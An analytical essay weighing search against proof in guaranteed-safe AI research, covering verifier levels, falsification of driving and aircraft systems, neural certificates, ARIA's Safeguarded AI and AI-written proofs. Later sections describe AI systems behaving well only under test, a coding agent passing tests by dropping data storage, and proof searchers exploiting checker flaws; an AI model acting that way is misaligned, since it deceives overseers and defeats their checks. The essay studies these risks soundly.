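Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
| 4 | Blackbox fuzzing: chooses new inputs according to how the system responded to earlier ones |
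| 5 | Whitebox fuzzing: also uses the system's internal states to reach new behavior |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines level 6 with whitebox fuzzing, trying the most worrying inputs first |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero for a full proof |
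| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that strong guarantees need verification at level 8 or above. A level 6 guarantee means little in practice. For example, a program that keeps trying random 32-byte inputs will eventually try them all, but there are about 10^77 of them. At level 8, the user can stop after an hour and know how much remains unchecked.

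Fuzzing appears at levels 4, 5 and 7, so a project that aims for level 9 but stalls at level 5 still has a tool for finding failures. The project also has a specification precise enough for a computer to check and a model of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues don't present this as the goal, though they expect partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote kill switches, to be useful even if their most ambitious plans fail.

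The scale doesn't measure how many failures a tool finds per hour. Level 7 can include gradient attacks, which were nearly as good as the best neural network verifier at finding counterexamples.

### The same parts, used for search

Each part has a second job:

| | In a proof | In a test harness |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The statement to prove | The pass/fail check on each run |
| World model | The assumptions | The simulator |
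| Verifier | Shows that no run fails | Chooses which runs to try |

Researchers call this use falsification. It means searching a model or simulator for runs that violate a specification, without claiming to prove that none exist. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes how the search introduces disturbances into a simulation, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road, and checks whether the resulting run violates the specification. The search doesn't need to analyze the AI system's internals, so it can handle neural networks far too large for a complete verifier.

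A plain pass/fail check gives the search little help, because a near miss and an uneventful run both count as passes. Falsification tools therefore turn the specification into a number. They usually start from a formula in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Corso and colleagues give this rule for two aircraft, with distances in feet:

```
always  not (horizontal < 500  and  vertical < 100)
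```

A tool can convert such a formula into a margin piece by piece:

- "x > c" becomes x − c, so it is positive when the condition holds.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest margin during the run, and "eventually" takes the highest.

For the aircraft, the margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal − 500) and (vertical − 100). Aircraft that are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 vertically have a margin of 200. The margin for the whole flight is its lowest value during the flight. An optimizer adjusts the disturbances to lower this margin, and if it falls below zero, the run is a counterexample. According to *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015), the introduction of such margins led to the idea of falsification by optimization.

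The margin can also mislead the optimizer. If the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 vertically, the margin is 4,500, and moving them 40 feet closer vertically doesn't change it. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the margin in this way, and that the margin can change abruptly when a different part of the formula starts to determine it.

### Two cars and a gap

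A braking example shows how the same model can serve both purposes. A self-driving car is following another car, both at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), when the lead car brakes suddenly. The self-driving car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The world model allows the lead car to brake at any constant rate b between 4 and 8 m/s², and the specification requires the gap to stay above zero.

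The self-driving car covers 20 meters while reacting and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.33 meters while braking. The lead car covers 20²/(2b) = 200/b meters. The gap left when both have stopped is therefore:

```
margin = gap + 200/b − 53.33
```

(If the lead car brakes very gently, the cars come closest while both are still moving, but not close enough to matter here.)

| Lead car's braking, m/s² | Margin with a 25 m gap | Margin with a 30 m gap |
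|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.67 m | 16.67 m |
| 6 | 5.00 m | 10.00 m |
| 7 | 0.24 m | 5.24 m |
| 8 | −3.33 m | 1.67 m |

With a 25-meter gap, a pass/fail check returns "pass" when the braking rate b is 5, 6 or 7. The margin shrinks each time, though, so an optimizer keeps increasing b and finds a crash once b exceeds about 7.06. With a 30-meter gap, the same search finds no crash. The margin only falls as b rises, so the worst case is b = 8, and the 1.67 meters left there prove that the whole range is safe.

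Suppose real cars can brake at 9 m/s². The proof is still correct about the world model, but it no longer applies to the road, where a 30-meter gap would end in a crash with a margin of −1.11 meters. The counterexample for the 25-meter gap still holds because real cars can also brake at 8 m/s², and an engineer can replay that crash on a test track with a dummy vehicle.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the world model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. They also want deployed systems to keep checking the model's assumptions and to switch to a simpler backup if an assumption fails. In the braking example, the switch may come too late if the car first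 learns that harder braking is possible when the car in front does it.

### Falsification with a real car

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere have built tools that work this way. Programs in their language, Scenic, describe a range of situations. For example, a short program can place a pedestrian at a crossing and vary when they step out, between 7 and 15 seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues name Scenic as one way to write a world model for driving.

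*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that draws situations from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator, computes the margin and records violations in an "error table". It varies meaningful features, such as the position and color of a car, rather than individual pixels. In one test, a simulated self-driving car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. In another test, a network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 trials when VerifAI varied properties such as the pole's length and mass.

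Crashes in a simulator matter only if they can also happen outside it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The specification required the centers of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 meters apart. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, about 2% of which violated the rule. The researchers then chose seven of the simulated cases and ran them on a test track with a pedestrian dummy:

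| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, then kept inching forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Poor planning likely caused four of the six unsafe runs, with the car switching between giving way and trying to pass first.

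Choosing track tests well saves a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day just to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. But the trial didn't compare these tests with ones engineers had chosen without the simulator, so it doesn't show how much the search improved on their judgment.

The simulator was useful for finding failures but too inaccurate for proof. One case had a margin of 3.35 meters in simulation, but on the track the car once broke the rule by 0.56 meters. When the researchers fed the track conditions back into the simulator, the simulated and real trajectories still differed by roughly 5 to 11 meters or seconds at the worst point. They concluded that they could not yet derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone. Three of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe were safe, but that kind of error wastes only a few minutes of track time.

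The Scenic team has also used the language on an aircraft navigation system from Boeing, according to *Scenic* (2020).

### Stress testing an aircraft warning system

Search has also contributed to certification. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

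Any sufficiently varied simulator will contain failures that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure, not just any failure. It scores each simulated flight as follows:

1. A near collision earns a bonus.
2. A flight without one loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
3. Every maneuver along the way adds the logarithm of its probability, so improbable maneuvers lower the score.

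The search tries different sequences of random seeds for the simulator and spends more time on those that have scored well. It needs no access to the warning system's internal workings.

Lee and colleagues found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. The starting situations were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near collisions in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft failures, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and all three were told to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

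The researchers also searched for cases in which one system failed and the other didn't. Starting from 2,700 situations each time, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. They reported that their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The evidence also included separate simulations, the largest with 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

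Such simulations can estimate risk as well as list failures, but a failure with a probability of one in a billion would take billions of ordinary simulations to measure (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Importance sampling reduces that number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correcting for the difference. If the simulator generates a dangerous encounter 100 times as often as it really occurs, each resulting failure counts as one hundredth of a failure. The result is still an estimate, so it doesn't meet level 9, which requires a sound bound.

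Other researchers have tried to prove ACAS X safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that earlier proofs hold under assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. Attempts at proof have also exposed failures. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a verifier that either proves a neural controller safe or lists all the regions where it fails. The verifier found networks proposed for ACAS X to be unsafe in level flight after each of six earlier instructions to climb or descend. The paper also reports a controller that performed very well on average but failed in unlikely winds, a flaw discovered only through verification.

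### Language models and agents

Researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and large language models, according to Katz and colleagues. The three parts could also test an AI agent that works on a computer. The specification might forbid the agent from deleting files its user hasn't mentioned. The world model would be a simulated computer with simulated users, and the search would generate emails and documents that might mislead the agent.

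A useful margin is harder to define here than for cars, because the agent either deletes a file or doesn't. A tester with access to the model might use the probability it assigns to the delete command. That could guide a search toward a single bad action, but would help less if the harm came from a long series of individually harmless actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an AI system might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well whenever it finds them. A search run only in simulation could then find no failures, however long it ran. Their paper points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

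### Counterexamples that help build a proof

Search can also be a step toward proof. A safety certificate is a function of a system's state that rules out every failure if it meets certain conditions. For the two cars, one such function is the spare distance: the gap, plus the distance the lead car needs to stop, minus the distance the self-driving car needs, including what is left of its reaction time. It proves that the cars never collide if it meets three conditions:

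- It is positive when the lead car starts to brake.
- It cannot be positive at the moment of a collision.
- It never falls, however hard the lead car brakes within the permitted range.

For complicated systems, writing such a function by hand may be hopeless, so researchers train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to act as one. Because training uses a finite set of examples, the network may meet the conditions on those examples but not elsewhere. A checker searches for a state in which a condition fails. If it finds one, it adds the state to the examples and training resumes.

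Suppose the first attempt for the 30-meter gap wrongly assumes that the lead car brakes at 6 m/s²:

```
spare = gap + (lead speed)²/12 − own stopping distance
      = 30  + 33.33            − 53.33                  =  10
```

This meets the first two conditions. But if the lead car brakes at 8, the spare distance starts to fall by 6.67 meters per second, so the checker returns that case as a counterexample. After more training, the next attempt divides by 16 instead of 12, which in effect assumes the hardest permitted braking. The spare distance then starts at 1.67 meters and never falls for any b up to 8, so the proof is complete.

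The car was safe at 30 meters, so the counterexample exposed a flaw only in the certificate. A fast search is enough to reject bad certificates, but accepting a certificate requires a sound verifier that covers every state. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research program, Ammann calls neural certificates promising because checking one takes far less work than finding it. The program's software is meant to store counterexamples from failed certificates and use them in the next round of search. Ammann also wants people to see counterexamples when they review a specification, since an unexpected one may reveal that the specification doesn't match what they intended.

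Dreossi and colleagues also use counterexamples in training, but for a different purpose. When a network misreads an image, VerifAI can add that image to the network's training data. This can improve the network but doesn't prove anything about it.

### A cautious world model raises false alarms

A world model that suits proof can be a poor fit for testing. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model overestimate what can happen, where this is feasible. For instance, nobody can predict people exactly, so the model could include a range of things a person might do, and the AI system would have to be safe in every case. As in the Motorola trial, a proof that covers too many possibilities still applies to the real world, but a search may return failures that cannot happen, which researchers call spurious counterexamples.

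Suppose the engineer in the braking example isn't sure how hard cars can brake and lets b go up to 12 m/s². A 40-meter gap is still provably safe, with 3.33 meters to spare, and the proof still holds if real cars brake at 9 m/s². For a 30-meter gap, the tool may report a crash at b = 12 m/s². If no car can brake that hard, the crash is spurious. But the engineer can't conclude that 30 meters is enough, because that gap is unsafe for any braking above about 8.57 m/s².

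Responding to unrealistic failures can make a system worse. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required one aircraft to climb or dive suddenly toward another as they were about to pass. Pilots rarely fly like that, and the simulator exaggerated the risk because it left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby traffic. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner in these cases, but pilots would then have received more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flight.

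Testers can attach probabilities to a cautious model, as adaptive stress testing does, or replay each failure in a more detailed simulator. Either adds work that a proof wouldn't need. A project might end up maintaining two world models, a cautious one for proof and a realistic one for testing.

The conflict is clearest when levels 1 and 5 of Dalrymple and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale for world models are compared. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. That would give the strongest guarantee but leave a tester with nothing to simulate. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. It is a poor basis for proof, but a tester could use it immediately.

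Many current AI world models resemble level 1 models. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that they predict well but often come without a statement of their assumptions, the bounds on their uncertainty or the conditions in which they are reliable. A tester can tolerate these omissions when it is safe to replay a failure on the real system, as it was with a pedestrian dummy on a closed track.

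## Would guaranteed-safe AI research pay off mainly through search or through proof?

The history of verification engines suggests a forecast: the tools researchers build to guarantee AI safety will be useful mainly for finding failures. The argument has five premises:

1. Researchers built verification engines to prove systems correct.
2. Engineers have gained more from the failures these engines find than from the proofs.
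3. The obstacles to proof, above all the difficulty of modeling a system and specifying what it should do, are at least as serious for AI.
4. People who deploy AI need the same things from these tools as people who deploy ordinary software.
5. Proof will remain expensive compared with search.

Premise 1 is only partly true. Model checkers began as tools for proof, but the developers of DART, KLEE and SAGE set out to find bugs, and King had chosen testing over proof in 1976. Much of the record therefore concerns people who used engines developed for proof to find bugs, so it is weaker evidence about what happens to a project that aims for proof from the start.

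Premise 2 holds for most software but not for Intel's execution cluster, CompCert or Amazon's access policies. There, the property was precise, the system was small or regular, and somebody needed to know that no failures remained. The premise also has a consequence its supporters may not want. Where the aim was to find bugs, fuzzers and then language models overtook solvers. If guaranteed-safe AI follows the same course, cheaper methods will take over the search as well, and only the specification and the simulator will stay useful.

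### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Two critics of guaranteed-safe AI give reasons to accept premise 3. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the worst AI threats involve people, bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. For example, engineers on the Perseverance Mars rover used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

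Dickson mainly criticizes the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and a Google project that mapped one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a finished proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether their machine was the one the proof described.

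Hatfield-Dodds makes a shorter case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds has worked on both search and proof, having maintained Hypothesis, a popular library that tests Python programs on random inputs and can also call an SMT solver. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of even a small language model are far too large to verify, and that moving the proof to a world model doesn't solve the problem because someone must then show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

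Nora Ammann, answering these criticisms, agrees that no model will be exact but thinks it doesn't need to be. A model can give a range for a quantity instead of an exact value, as the braking example did with the lead car, and still support a proof. Ammann suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, which doesn't require simulating a body. If no pair of proteins could let the virus into a cell, it is harmless.

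This problem is much smaller than Dickson's, but the check has drawbacks. Ammann concedes that it would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only infection, while Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts into cells deliberately. The prediction of how two proteins interact would also have to be sound. In a more modest design, the machine would make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove, without relying on biology, that the software enforces the list, and biologists would remain responsible for what is on it.

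Ammann's second reply relies on runtime monitoring and backup systems, which Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend. In one such design, an AI controller operates a system such as a power grid while a simpler controller stands by as a backup. The verifier only has to check that the backup could still bring the grid to safety after the next step or two, not that the AI will always act well. If the check fails, the backup takes over. Ammann's plan for the British program Safeguarded AI also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. Critics have objected that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. This objection applies more to the word "guaranteed" than to the engineering, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor is there to detect signs that it isn't.

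Finally, Ammann argues that the research would be worthwhile even if it never covered most AI systems. In Ammann's view, it suits power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand fairly well, but not chatbots, and securing critical software alone would be a large gain. Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. By this point the two disagree mainly about how much of the danger lies in areas where verifiers work, and less about what verifiers can do.

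The critics' points weaken the case for both search and proof. Testers lack a simulated human body just as provers do. An inexact driving simulator still led researchers to real failures because they could replay simulated failures on a track, but releasing a virus to check a simulated result would be too dangerous. Where no usable world model exists and experiments are too dangerous, the precedent gives no reason to expect much from search or proof.

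### Where a list of failures is not enough

Premise 4 is weaker, because AI safety differs from ordinary debugging in four ways that seem to favor proof.

A gatekeeper approves or blocks each action before an AI system takes it, so it must give a verdict every time, whereas a bug finder can stop when its budget runs out. Suppose the gatekeeper simulates each proposed action 3,000 times and approves those that never fail. Passing that test is good evidence only that an action's failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If the system takes a million actions a day, as many as 1,000 of them could still go wrong. To support a stronger verdict, the gatekeeper needs a proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure.

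However, such a gatekeeper also blocks every safe action that it can't prove safe. Amazon can accept this because its policies are simple and the solvers usually return an answer. If a gatekeeper blocked a third of an AI system's useful work, the operator would be tempted to switch the gatekeeper off. Requiring a proof doesn't ensure that one can be found, so this difference mainly favors gatekeepers for narrow tasks.

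Another difference is that one missed catastrophe may outweigh any number of bugs found. If a search prevents 99 failures that would have cost £1 million each but misses one that costs £10 billion, the loss is about a hundred times the saving, even though the search would look successful if judged by the number of failures found.

Proofs can also miss catastrophes, because the worst ones may involve something the world model leaves out. Suppose the model includes the causes of 60% of the risk. A complete proof removes that 60%, while a search that finds four fifths of the failures in the model removes 48%. Neither removes any of the other 40% unless testers also examine the real system. Proof's advantage in this example is 12 percentage points, and it would be smaller if the model covered less of the risk.

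Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might also behave well only in tests. Ordinary programs rarely do this. Volkswagen's emissions software did, but engineers had programmed it to. A gatekeeper avoids the problem by checking the action the system proposes, so good behavior in an earlier test doesn't affect the result.

To keep a system from behaving differently under test, testers can replay recorded inputs from real use. This works because a network with fixed weights computes the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input, including any random numbers it uses. But testers can't easily invent a rare emergency that the system couldn't tell from a real one, and emergencies are what they most need to test.

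The last difference is that test results become weaker evidence once developers train on the failures they find, whereas a sound proof keeps its value. If a system fails 50 of 1,000 test scenarios and its developers train it until it passes them all, the 1,000 passes are no longer good evidence about other scenarios. A sound proof covers every case in the model, however the developers arrived at the system, which is why training a neural certificate on counterexamples does no harm if a verifier later checks it.

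Developers can hold back some scenarios, or generate new ones with a language such as Scenic, as long as they don't train on those too. Fresh scenarios restore the evidence only for the kinds of situations the generator produces. Training against a specification can also undermine a proof, because the system may learn to satisfy the specification without doing what its author intended.

These differences show that some users of AI will need assurance that search can't give. They don't show that researchers can supply it.

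### What ARIA changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has already had to revise its plans for Safeguarded AI, a program it backs with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

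In November 2025 the program dropped its machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million to one nonprofit. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team no longer seemed worth funding. The program would instead expand its toolkit for modeling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

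The program then canceled the second phase of its work on physical systems, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In its revised thesis of May 2026, the program moved the £18 million into tooling, made cybersecurity the first application, and acknowledged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The goal in the funding documents is still verified software, with bug hunting in a supporting role. In a £20 million call for proposals, Ammann offers to fund three to six "blue teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. Projects without meaningful formal assurances are ineligible. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team has six weeks to build and verify, and then an independent red team has one week to attack the result. The red team is there because the specification may be incomplete or the threat model may omit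 a real attack. The red team's budget of £2–3 million is 10% to 15% of the total. Counterexamples aid the search for proofs and help people audit specifications.

The change of scope fits the critics' view in one respect, since the program moved its first demonstrations from the physical world, where models are rough, to software, where they can be nearly exact. ARIA gives other reasons for the move, including the urgency of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback that software allows, and the thesis still lists physical systems as a later goal. It is too early to judge the results, because in November 2026 Ammann's program was still inviting blue teams to apply and had not announced its first selections.

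### AI lowers the cost of proof

Premise 5 is less plausible than it used to be. Proving most software correct was impractical because people had to write the proofs. The proof for the seL4 kernel, for example, took more than 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes proofs. A small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, and the model tries again.

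Within a year AI systems were doing this for real software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so they already had fuzz tests, and the project used those as specifications. Where a fuzz test looks for an input that crashes the library, the proof establishes that there is none:

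```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory error or failed assertion
```

Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's report on the study (2026). Christakis and Godefroid had to limit files to 110 bytes when they verified the Windows cursor parser, and the new limit is about 600,000 times higher.

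The proofs cover only the functions that the fuzz tests call, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. A library that never crashes can still return wrong results, but in one case Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to its published standard.

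During the project, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A proof attempt has to account for every path, so it fails at bugs that a fuzzer may never reach. Search and proof didn't compete for resources in this case, because Claude found the bugs by trying to prove that there were none.

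Google DeepMind attempted a harder kind of specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code, down to its machine instructions. They take up about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives the looser figure of over three million.) The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

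Smaller companies are doing similar work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs. The researchers combined AI models with expert guidance.

AI has also reduced the work of finding bugs, as curl's maintainers have seen, so the effort of proof relative to search may have changed less than these results suggest. Line counts are also a poor measure of effort. But search was already practical, so AI mainly lets developers do more of it, while making proof feasible for libraries whose maintainers would never have attempted it.

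Mathematics offers separate evidence on whether AI can do more than search, because an open conjecture can be settled by either a proof or a counterexample. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, which might suggest that search accounted for much of the success. The list has grown since then. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

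So AI's successes in mathematics include proofs as well as counterexamples. They are little evidence about premise 3, though, because a famous conjecture is already stated exactly, and proving it doesn't require a model of the world.

### Why specifications remain the bottleneck

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but people must decide whether that statement is the one that matters. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, Gradient Flow, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed every test, and it would also have passed formal verification if the specification had left out storage.

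Even a specification that looks complete can have this kind of gap. Lorica also discusses lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof of this property:

```
for every file x:   decompress(compress(x)) = x
```

A program that returns every file unchanged, and so compresses nothing, also satisfies the property. Someone has to notice this and add a requirement about the output. An AI system under pressure to finish a proof has an incentive to prove only the weaker property.

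AI-written proofs also make flaws in the proof checker matter more. Dalrymple argued that a checker's feedback is much harder to game than a set of tests, which is probably right, but gaming it is still possible. Ammann's call for proposals warns that AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaws in the checkers, and asks teams to consider verifying the checkers themselves. Lean has already had a soundness bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. In many cases, including the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

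Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain why this affects proof more than search. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software kit into formal models and got 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts. The fixes are valuable even if the models contain mistakes, because developers can check each bug against the real code. But the run doesn't prove the code correct, because Claude wrote both the model and the properties. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows logically. They add that the models can be reused to guide fuzzing and later tests.

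In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would soon help with modeling and specification. The 2026 results fit this view fairly well. Anthropic could generate specifications automatically because developers had spent years writing fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. For Signal, cryptographers had long ago defined what a secure protocol must do, and people still guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

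Nobody has a comparable stock of specifications for what an AI agent must not do to the people around it. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a rule against false statements would miss a genuine photograph that misleads because it is presented out of context. A tester can start with a rough rule and improve it whenever a reported failure turns out to be harmless. But a gatekeeper whose rule is too weak will approve harmful actions, and its operators may learn of the gap only from the resulting harm.
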